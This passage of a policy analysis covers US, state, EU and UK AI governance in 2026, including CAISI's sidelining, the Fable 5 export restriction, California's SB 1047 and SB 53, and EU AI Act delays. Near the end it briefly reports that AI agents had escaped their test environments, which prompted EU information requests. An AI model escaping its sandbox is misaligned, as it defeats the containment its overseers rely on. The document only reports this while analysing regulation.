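Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, defended CAISI in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. No other senator signed it. Budd argued that published tests help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American companies about insecure models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also praised the NSA's expertise. He asked for CAISI to work alongside other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible," but not for it to take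 over the testing. The letter had no legal force, and CAISI's reports did not resume.

CAISI had no authorizing statute, so it could not delay a release or make a developer fix a flaw, and other agencies were free to ignore its findings. No law required it to publish either, so White House officials could silence it without asking Congress. It also had little money and a staff of about 30. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan.

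CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and by November the head of NIST was also acting as CAISI's director. A statute might not have prevented this, since CISA has one and still lost a third of its staff and went without a confirmed leader. The bills in Congress that would establish CAISI in statute would therefore protect its tasks better than its staff and leadership.

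The UK AI Security Institute also lacks a statute, but it has much more influence than CAISI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by CAISI. The UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and it works closely with other British agencies. The lack of a statute made CAISI easy to sideline, but the White House also had to want to sideline it.

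### The restriction on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards, in the second week of June. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, directed the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Bullock points out that Anthropic had to withdraw Fable from the public entirely because it could not readily check every user's nationality. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau had apparently heard from another company that foreign adversaries might get around the limits on using the models to find software flaws. Anthropic called the government's actions overblown.

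The bureau relied on its export-control powers, not on Executive Order 14409. The order's clause against mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The administration could therefore deny creating a licensing scheme on June 2 and impose something close to one ten days later without contradicting the text. Bullock calls the restriction a de facto licensing regime, objects that Anthropic had no due process, and doubts that export-control law was a sound basis for it.

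Commerce issued the directive, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a contest among people with access to the president. They included Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence. The department's technical experts at CAISI seem to have tested the model days before the restriction, but they had no power over the model and their results made little difference. The bureau with that power apparently acted on an outside tip.

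Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, according to Transformer. Gold reports that the two sides resolved the matter and that the models became widely available. Neither account gives the date or the terms, so it is unclear whether Anthropic strengthened its safeguards or Commerce decided the existing ones were good enough.

Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to government-approved partners. OpenAI objected that this approach was not sustainable, but the release was delayed until the administration agreed to it. After what happened to Anthropic, developers had good reason to doubt that complying with such a request was optional.

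### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The six companies that signed the White House accord on September 29 agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Trump called these voluntary commitments "morally binding" (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). They may also have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such promises can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

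The administration has not explained how it will monitor the accord, according to the Associated Press. It has also left the role of government testers unclear. If companies hire outside auditors, CAISI and the NSA could check the auditors' work, concentrate on tests that need classified information, or do neither.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order did not change any statute, so the new name brought no new powers.

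On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. The four report to Trump and Wiles, and none comes from the Commerce Department. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent would also take part.

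The force must review how agencies learn about AI breaches and failures, and recommend better ways to respond, including with powers the government already has. It also has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its report is therefore due in February 2027, after the new Congress convenes.

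On October 16, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." But the force's creation gave it no new legal power to punish a company that did not report them. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority he would have or whether he would review the most advanced models.

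Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress CAISI's findings, while others think it could gain prominence and perhaps money. CAISI still does technical work, and in late October Scale AI published 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI to test how models handle requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. The roughly 30 models Scale tested usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

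### Overlapping tasks and disagreement over regulation

If the unnamed officials are right, overlapping tasks explain why the May announcement was removed and CAISI's reports were paused. CAISI and the agencies named in the June order could each claim the job of testing models' hacking abilities, and the White House restricted CAISI's public work while it set up the new arrangement. This mainly reduced what the public learned about the results. The testing itself seems to have carried on as before, according to two people familiar with CAISI who spoke to Transformer.

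The delay in signing the order had more to do with disagreement over regulation than with competition between agencies. Trump cancelled the May signing because he worried the order would hold back American companies. He signed it 12 days later, after the review window had shrunk by two-thirds. Putting CAISI in sole charge would not have removed that worry. It would not have produced a binding testing rule either, because Trump opposed one.

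The three lead agencies and the offices they had to consult finished the framework about 60 days after Trump signed the order, so sharing the job caused little delay at that stage. Outsiders can't judge the framework's quality, however, because it is unpublished. The problem in the Fable 5 case was that the government acted unpredictably. One part of it restricted the model before the new tests existed, and senior officials elsewhere then worked to reverse the decision.

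There is good reason to involve several agencies in testing, because no single one has all the necessary knowledge. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce on AI and national security that the institute, which later became CAISI, set up in November 2024. The Energy Department and ten of its laboratories joined, as did the NSA, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. Together they could cover nuclear, biological and cyber risks. Some tests also need secret information. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only the government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. But running every test through the NSA could complicate work with companies because of the agency's secrecy rules.

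By May 2026 the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies, with CAISI as chair coordinating their testing. Executive Order 14409 has three lead agencies and no chair, although the NSA's director alone decides which models it covers. If the reported ban on interagency meetings applied to the taskforce, the White House had shut CAISI out of a group CAISI was supposed to lead.

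## How state regulators, legislatures and governors clashed

CAISI was easy to sideline partly because no statute established it. The California Privacy Protection Agency had a much firmer legal basis, since voters created it in 2020 by passing Proposition 24. It still gave up much of its plan to regulate automated decisions after legislators, business groups and the governor objected.

### California's rules on automated decisions

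Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules letting people opt out of automated decisions and find out how a business makes them, but it did not define the technology this covered. The agency's draft covered software that makes a decision, replaces a human decision-maker or substantially helps one. It would probably have applied to a bank that used software to score loan applicants, even if an employee made the final choice. Businesses would also have had to assess the privacy risks of targeted advertising.

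The agency formally proposed the rules in November 2024 and took comments until February 19, 2025. On the last day, 18 of the state's 120 legislators, from both parties, submitted *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (California Legislature, 2025), a letter on official letterhead. They argued that Proposition 24 does not mention AI and that the agency had no authority to regulate it. They also objected that the whole package, which included cybersecurity audits, was estimated to cost $3.5 billion in the first year and cause 98,000 initial job losses.

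The lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, later confirmed that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). The letter is better evidence of what business groups wanted than of what the legislature as a whole did, although 18 members chose to sign it.

Their legal argument was weak. Jennifer Sheridan, a privacy lawyer writing for IAPP, pointed out that Proposition 24 expressly orders the agency to write rules on automated decisions and does not require it to consult the legislature. She doubted that anyone could write such rules without affecting businesses' use of AI. The legislature also could not easily take the power back, because lawmakers can amend Proposition 24 only in ways that further its purpose.

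Elected officials could also influence the agency through appointments, since the governor, the attorney general and legislative leaders choose its five board members. CalMatters' *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025) reports that Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting of the AI rules, and Ashkan Soltani, the executive director, both left in the months before the retreat. Both had a reputation for siding with consumers, but their departures don't prove that anyone pushed them out.

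The board made its first large cuts on April 4. One member, Alastair Mactaggart, warned that if the rules passed, "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties," according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom sent his own letter on April 23, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. He told the board that it could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate," as quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. The letter came after the April 4 cuts, but Newsom wrote that his office had been raising concerns with the agency's staff for a year, so he may have influenced the cuts before sending it.

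In May the board voted unanimously to put a narrower version out for comment. But Mactaggart thought it was too broad, while the chair, Jennifer Urban, worried that the board had cut it "to the bone," according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

The new version dropped targeted advertising and every reference to artificial intelligence. It also took insurance and criminal justice off the list of important decisions. The biggest change narrowed the definition of automated decisions to those made without human involvement. A bank could avoid the rules by having an employee review each loan score, provided the employee understood the score, looked at other relevant information and had the authority to overrule the software.

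Agency staff estimated that the changes would reduce businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt 90 percent of the businesses originally covered, CalMatters reports. Even $834 million is far below the $3.5 billion in the legislators' letter, but the two estimates probably cover different parts of the package or different drafts.

The California Privacy Protection Agency usually justified a cut in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* by saying it would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time." The agency added that it might revisit the definitions later. The board adopted the rules 5–0 on July 24, 2025, and the state office that reviews regulations gave its approval in September. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions, according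 to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The compliance deadline is more than six years after the vote on Proposition 24.

Neither side was happy with the result. On the day of the vote, the state's Chamber of Commerce complained that the board had seemingly ignored the governor and legislators (CalChamber, 2025). Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, said voters had asked for protections that large companies had not weakened.

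This dispute was about an agency's authority, but it did not end in gridlock, because the agency finished its rules. Ferejohn and Shipan's model predicts that an agency will sometimes retreat without any new law, as this one did. But the case is a poor test of the model, because the board also faced threats of lawsuits and leadership changes, and the legislature had only a limited ability to overturn its rules.

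### SB 1047 and the Board of Frontier Models

While the privacy agency was preparing its draft, California's legislature tried to regulate frontier models directly. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the Senate in May 2024 and the Assembly in August. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and the attorney general could have sued those that broke the law.

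SB 1047 would have split control of the rules between the state's Government Operations Agency and a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to update the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after that, and the board would have had to approve each update before it took effect, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The agency would also have set binding requirements for auditors, as CIO Dive notes. Developers would not have needed the board's permission to release a model, although Newsom made it sound like a licensing body in his veto message by describing it as overseeing the development of AI models.

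Requiring both the agency and the board to agree created an extra veto point, but the bill limited the effects of a stall. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), if the agency missed the 2027 deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force until a new one was ready, so the delay would not have freed developers from their duties. However, the definition might have become outdated as models became more capable with less computing power.

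Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The bill's rulemaking power could not have solved this problem, because the agency could change the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum, which was written into the bill itself. A dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch would therefore have remained exempt.

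Newsom also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a developer's system was used in high-risk settings. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he promised to work with the legislature on another approach. Wiener said the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions, "particularly given Congress's continuing paralysis," as quoted by Legal Dive.

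### What SB 53 left out

Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on those recommendations. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
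| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |
| Who can change which models are covered | A state agency, with the board's approval | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's technology department |

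SB 53 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million. An earlier version had also let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend such changes to the legislature.

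Having the legislature update the law's definition of a developer removes the risk that an agency will fail to do so, but both chambers and the governor must now agree before the law can cover a new kind of developer. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, so nobody yet knows how quickly the legislature will act on them.

SB 53 gives the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, one useful rulemaking power. The office can designate federal rules that meet certain conditions, and developers can then follow those rules for incident reporting instead. If Congress passes a reporting requirement, California could avoid duplication without amending its own law.

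### Colorado's repeated delays

Colorado passed a broader AI law in May 2024 that was due to take effect in February 2026, according to IAPP. It addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, and would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to avoid discriminating. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he had reservations and urged lawmakers to improve it before it took effect.

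Colorado legislators failed to agree on a revision of the state's AI law in the 2025 regular session. Governor Jared Polis called a special session that August, but negotiations over who should be liable for a discriminatory system broke down again. The legislature delayed the law's start date to June 30, 2026, and in 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one before the original duties took effect.

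The approaching deadline worked like the strict default in the formal models and should have made compromise easier, because many of those involved disliked the law. It did get lawmakers to resume negotiations, but they found it easier to agree on a later date than on a better law. Sunset clauses have the same weakness, since the legislature that sets a deadline can usually postpone it.

Colorado's law was in gridlock for about two years, and during that time companies did not have to comply with either version.

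### Rulemaking power in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets safety and reporting duties for large frontier developers from January 1, 2027. It gives an office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers, but its law gives no agency a comparable power.

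Suppose a statute requires an "independent" auditor but does not say whether the audit firm may also earn large consulting fees from the developer it is auditing. An agency with rulemaking power could settle the question for every developer at once. If the agency lacks that power, the legislature has to settle it, or a court does after somebody brings a case. In the meantime, developers and auditors might adopt the loosest reading they think they can defend.

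Under the Illinois approach, duties can begin on the date in the statute even if officials are late, and no governor can weaken them by pressing an agency to narrow its rules, as Newsom did in California. But if a term proves unworkable, only lawmakers can fix it, and they may disagree for as long as Colorado's lawmakers did.

New York's office can adapt faster if it acts, but it could stall by missing a deadline, losing staff or giving in to lobbying. Any duty that depends on its rules would then be delayed, as under the FRONTIER Act. SB 1047 combined the two approaches by writing a usable definition into the statute and letting an agency replace it later.

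### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, to discourage states from regulating AI. It singled out Colorado's law as an example of what was wrong with state regulation. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order assigned federal agencies tasks that might weaken such laws.

| Task | Agency | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Justice Department | January 10, 2026 |
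| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 |
| Explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission | March 11, 2026 |
| Consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones | Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after Commerce identifies the state laws |

The Justice Department set up its task force on time, but Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission both missed their March deadline. Commerce's delay mattered more because it could also hold up the Federal Communications Commission, whose deadline depended on Commerce's list.

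The order did not need a vote, but Commerce and the two commissions still missed its deadlines, most likely because the work was hard. Commerce had to judge many different state laws, and the commissions had to find authority in older federal statutes that contain little or nothing about AI. The commissions also had reason to be careful, because a court could reject a weak claim of authority.

The privacy agency had faced a similar threat from Congress. In May 2025 it wrote to a House committee to oppose the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Opposes Enforcement Moratorium in House Energy & Commerce Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). It was defending its authority less than two weeks after narrowing its rules under pressure from Sacramento.

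### Whether states filled the gap

States have given the public some protection that Congress has not. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state, so the law reaches much of the industry. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They may not make materially false statements about those risks, and employees who report serious dangers have legal protection. The attorney general can seek penalties (California Governor's Office, 2025).

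SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it assesses and limits risks, but it sets no safety standard and, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, does not prescribe what the explanations must contain. Under the law, no state official tests the model or can hold back its release. For a company large enough to face the stricter duties, each penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, although the company could incur more than one.

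The reporting duty also has gaps. Developers have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) only if the theft results in death or injury, so officials may not learn of it in time to prevent the first injury. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. The public therefore has little evidence so far of whether the system works.

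States have mostly adopted disclosure rules, which do not replace the missing federal testing requirement, and they were not trying to do all of that work themselves. Newsom's veto message cited work on national security risks by the federal AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, as one reason to wait for better evidence. California was therefore counting on a federal body that the White House could silence without a vote.

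## How the European Union and the United Kingdom handled missed decisions

Unlike CAISI, the EU's AI Office gets its powers from a statute, the AI Act. But the Act left much of the detail to other bodies and set a deadline for each task, and many of those bodies finished late. The Union responded in July 2026 by postponing some of the Act's main duties. The United Kingdom has had no comparable deadlines because its government has not put a frontier AI bill before Parliament.

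### Who decides under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and "high-risk" AI systems, which are meant for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and border control. The AI Office supervises the models and can request technical documents, evaluate a model, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use.

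A single product can therefore have two supervisors. If a French start-up builds a tutoring app on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises the model and a French authority supervises the app. If OpenAI sells its own chatbot built on the same model, the AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gave the AI Office more of this work. The office now also supervises systems whose model comes from another company in the same group, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system the office supervises, it can ask the office to step in. The office could previously leave such a request unanswered, but now has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't.

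The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, advises the Commission. Under the original Act, the AI Office and the Board assessed codes of practice together. The Commission now makes that assessment alone, although it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. This removed a possible veto point, because a disagreement with the Board can no longer leave a code unassessed. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), but its role is only advisory.

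Much of the practical detail for high-risk systems comes from outside government. The Act requires a company to manage its system's risks, for example, but leaves open which methods are good enough. The European Commission asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to answer such questions in technical standards. It then reviews each finished standard, as its *General FAQ* explains, and can cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Once a standard is cited, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

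A company can comply without a standard if it shows that its own methods are adequate, so the high-risk duties could have started without any standards. Companies would have paid more to comply and known less about what an inspector would accept.

### Which dates passed

| Task | Responsible body | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | CEN and CENELEC | April 2025, later August 2026 | First standard adopted July 12, 2026 |
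| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Commission | February 2, 2026 | Still in draft in late July 2026 |
| Template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale | Commission | February 2, 2026 | New due date of September 2, 2027 |
| Naming of national authorities | Member states | August 2, 2025 | Late in some countries |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | AI Office | May 2, 2025 | Published July 10, 2025 |

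The longest delay was in the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared, and set a deadline of April 2025. That left the drafters nine months to work with the finished law. In the spring of 2025 the Commission replaced its request and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to begin, so companies would have had almost no time to adapt even if the standards had arrived on time.

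This history comes from the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials that September. It attributes the delay to technical complexity, the time needed for consensus and the many new experts who had never drafted a standard. The drafting committee includes businesses, researchers, consumers and campaign groups from more than 20 countries, who have to agree on the text. The presentation appears to come from the committee's own secretariat, so it may play down disputes among members. It also projected that the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so EU governments knew almost a year ahead that the August date was at risk.

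In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC removed one of their own veto points. A draft standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members and the public comment, and then a formal vote. Under an exceptional measure described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result at the enquiry can skip the vote. The drafters deal with any comments in the next edition, so a standard can come into use before some objections are answered.

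The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, or how a company organises and checks its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it a significant milestone. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became usable for legal purposes on October 14, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Standards on harder technical questions were further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was only a draft for enquiry in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard reached the same stage that month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as its publication date.

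The Commission also missed a deadline of its own. Andrews, in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, reports that it had until February 2, 2026 to explain how to tell whether a system is high-risk. It had released a draft by mid-June, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, still described the guidelines as drafts after the amending law appeared on July 24.

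The code of practice for general-purpose models was only about ten weeks late. Independent experts wrote its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed it on August 1, 2025, one day before the duties it explains began to apply, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes. Signing is voluntary. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

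### How Parliament and the Council moved the dates

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the amendments on November 19, 2025, and would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. The duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that enough support for companies was available, or on fixed final dates if that confirmation came too late. Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept the fixed dates. The duties will now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. If the standards are late again, the dates will not change unless lawmakers pass another amendment.

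Parliament and the Council had to agree before August 2, 2026, when the original duties would have begun automatically. Parliament adopted its amendments on March 26, according to the European Parliament (2026). The two sides expected a deal in late April but disagreed about how the Act should apply to products already covered by their own EU safety laws, Mondaq (2026) reports. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* dates the failed talks to April 29 and the deal to May 7, after a nine-hour session.

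The deal took machinery largely out of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the separate law on machinery, and these must apply by August 2028. AI Law Wiki attributes the change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The amending law confirms the change, but a wiki is weak evidence of what caused it.

Parliament gave its final approval on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The law took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline. The law firm Garrigues said the law was published at the very last minute.

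The August date put pressure on both institutions, just as the start date of Colorado's AI law had put pressure on legislators there. Both institutions preferred a later start, and neither could get it without the other's agreement. That probably helped them settle the argument over products within about a week of the failed talks. But anyone who cared more about machinery than about the start date also had a reason to hold out, because the pressure on the other side grew as August approached.

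Because of the postponement, some high-risk systems will never have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Act exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. For example, a company that first sells a program for screening job applicants in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original date, it would have had to meet them from the start. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

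Lawmakers didn't always think companies needed finished guidance before a rule took effect. The amending law also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on December 2, 2026, although the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Without a technical standard, a ban is easier to follow than a duty to manage risk, and few legislators would have wanted to defend a delay.

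### Two fallback powers that the Commission has not used

The original Act gave the Commission two ways to supply a missing text itself. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 41* and a published copy of *Article 56*.

| | Article 41 | Article 56(9) |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Standards for high-risk systems or general-purpose models | A code of practice for general-purpose models |
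| Trigger | The standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, and no citation of a suitable standard exists or is likely within a reasonable period | Nobody can finish a code by August 2, 2025, or the AI Office finds the code inadequate |
| What the Commission may write | Common specifications | Common rules |
| Procedure | Inform the EU's committee on standards, consult the Act's advisory forum, then hold a vote of member states' officials | Hold a vote of member states' officials |
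| Effect | Regulators presume that a company following the specifications complies; others must justify an equivalent solution | The rules set out how companies carry out their duties |
| When it ends | The Commission repeals the specifications once it cites a standard that covers the same ground | No end date |

The Commission can decline to use either power even when the conditions are met. Both powers also depend on the kind of committee vote that repeatedly produced no majority on genetically modified crops.

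The Commission has not needed Article 56(9), because it endorsed the code one day before the deadline. The power may still have helped. A company that disliked the draft code had to consider that the Commission might write binding rules instead, and the date when it could start was known. But the AI Office also had more control over the code than over the standards, and the code covered far fewer companies. Either difference could explain why the code was finished sooner than the standards.

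The August 2025 date seems to limit only the first of the two triggers, so the Commission could probably still write common rules if the AI Office later found the code inadequate. The amending law removed the Commission's power to make the code itself valid across the Union through a committee vote. Lawmakers reasoned that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval.

MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that Commission officials told EU lawmakers they were not considering common specifications, the Article 41 fallback, even though the standards were late. The wording of Article 41 made this position somewhat easier to defend. After the Commission moved the standards deadline to August 2026, it was harder to argue before that month that CEN and CENELEC had missed a deadline. The Commission also has to conclude that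 no standard is likely to be ready for citation within a reasonable period before it can use the fallback. The standards bodies could usually point to a delivery date some months away, so the fallback can remain unused even when standards are repeatedly delayed.

Under the Act's introductory text, as reproduced by Springlex, the Commission should also consider, before turning to common specifications, whether technical complexity caused the delay. The standards committee gave complexity as one of its main explanations.

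### Why lawmakers postponed the duties instead

The amending law cites late standards, guidance and national authorities as reasons for moving the dates, but it does not explain why Article 41 was a worse option. It also cites late common specifications, even though only the Commission could have written those and its officials had told lawmakers they were not planning to.

Writing the specifications would have required the Commission to settle the same technical questions as the standards committee, while the AI Office was also preparing to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Companies might have had to adapt twice, first to the specifications and then to the standards that replaced them. The specifications also would not have addressed the lack of national authorities in some countries, where companies would have had new duties and no regulator to consult about them.

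Postponement also suited the people who had to agree to it. Governments that had been slow to name their authorities voted in the Council on whether to allow more time. Companies avoided costs that, according to the law, were heavier than expected. People whose job applications or exam results are processed by high-risk systems lost the most from the delay, and they had no comparable role in the negotiations.

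The practical obstacles are good reasons to doubt that Article 41 could have kept the August 2026 date in place, but weaker reasons not to use it in the sixteen extra months before December 2027. CEN and CENELEC have now missed the second deadline for the cybersecurity standard, so the Commission has a better case for using Article 41 than it had in 2025. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, says several EU laws already provide for such specifications because late standards leave companies with uncertainty and extra costs.

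This delay doesn't fit the usual picture of gridlock, because Parliament and the Council agreed to change the existing policy by postponing it. They passed the amending law in about eight months, which is quick for a change to a major statute.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The amending law did not change the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties began on August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Two days before its enforcement powers began, it announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office and a tool for whistleblowers, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

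The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending two sets of formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Arab48 reports instead that the 30-odd companies were asked about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more convincing because it describes the two sets separately and explains why the office chose the second group.

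The safety requests came after AI agents had escaped their test environments. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab48 cautioned that a request does not itself establish a breach. No fine or restriction on a general-purpose model appears to have followed by early December. On December 2 the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta requests about apps that create fake nude images, but it did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

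If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. But etailment reports that in September the Commission was still building secure facilities for such tests. Until they are ready, the office will depend heavily on what developers and outside evaluators tell it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the Union had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. The information requests do little to test that claim, because the hard decision would be to take a popular model off the market.

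The AI Office moved quickly partly because it did not need the member states to vote first. A letter asking for documents is also far easier to write than a technical standard, so the comparison with CEN and CENELEC has limits.

### The United Kingdom's missing bill

The UK AI Security Institute has the opposite problem from the AI Office. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* notes that the institute already tests leading models, but only with the developers' voluntary cooperation.

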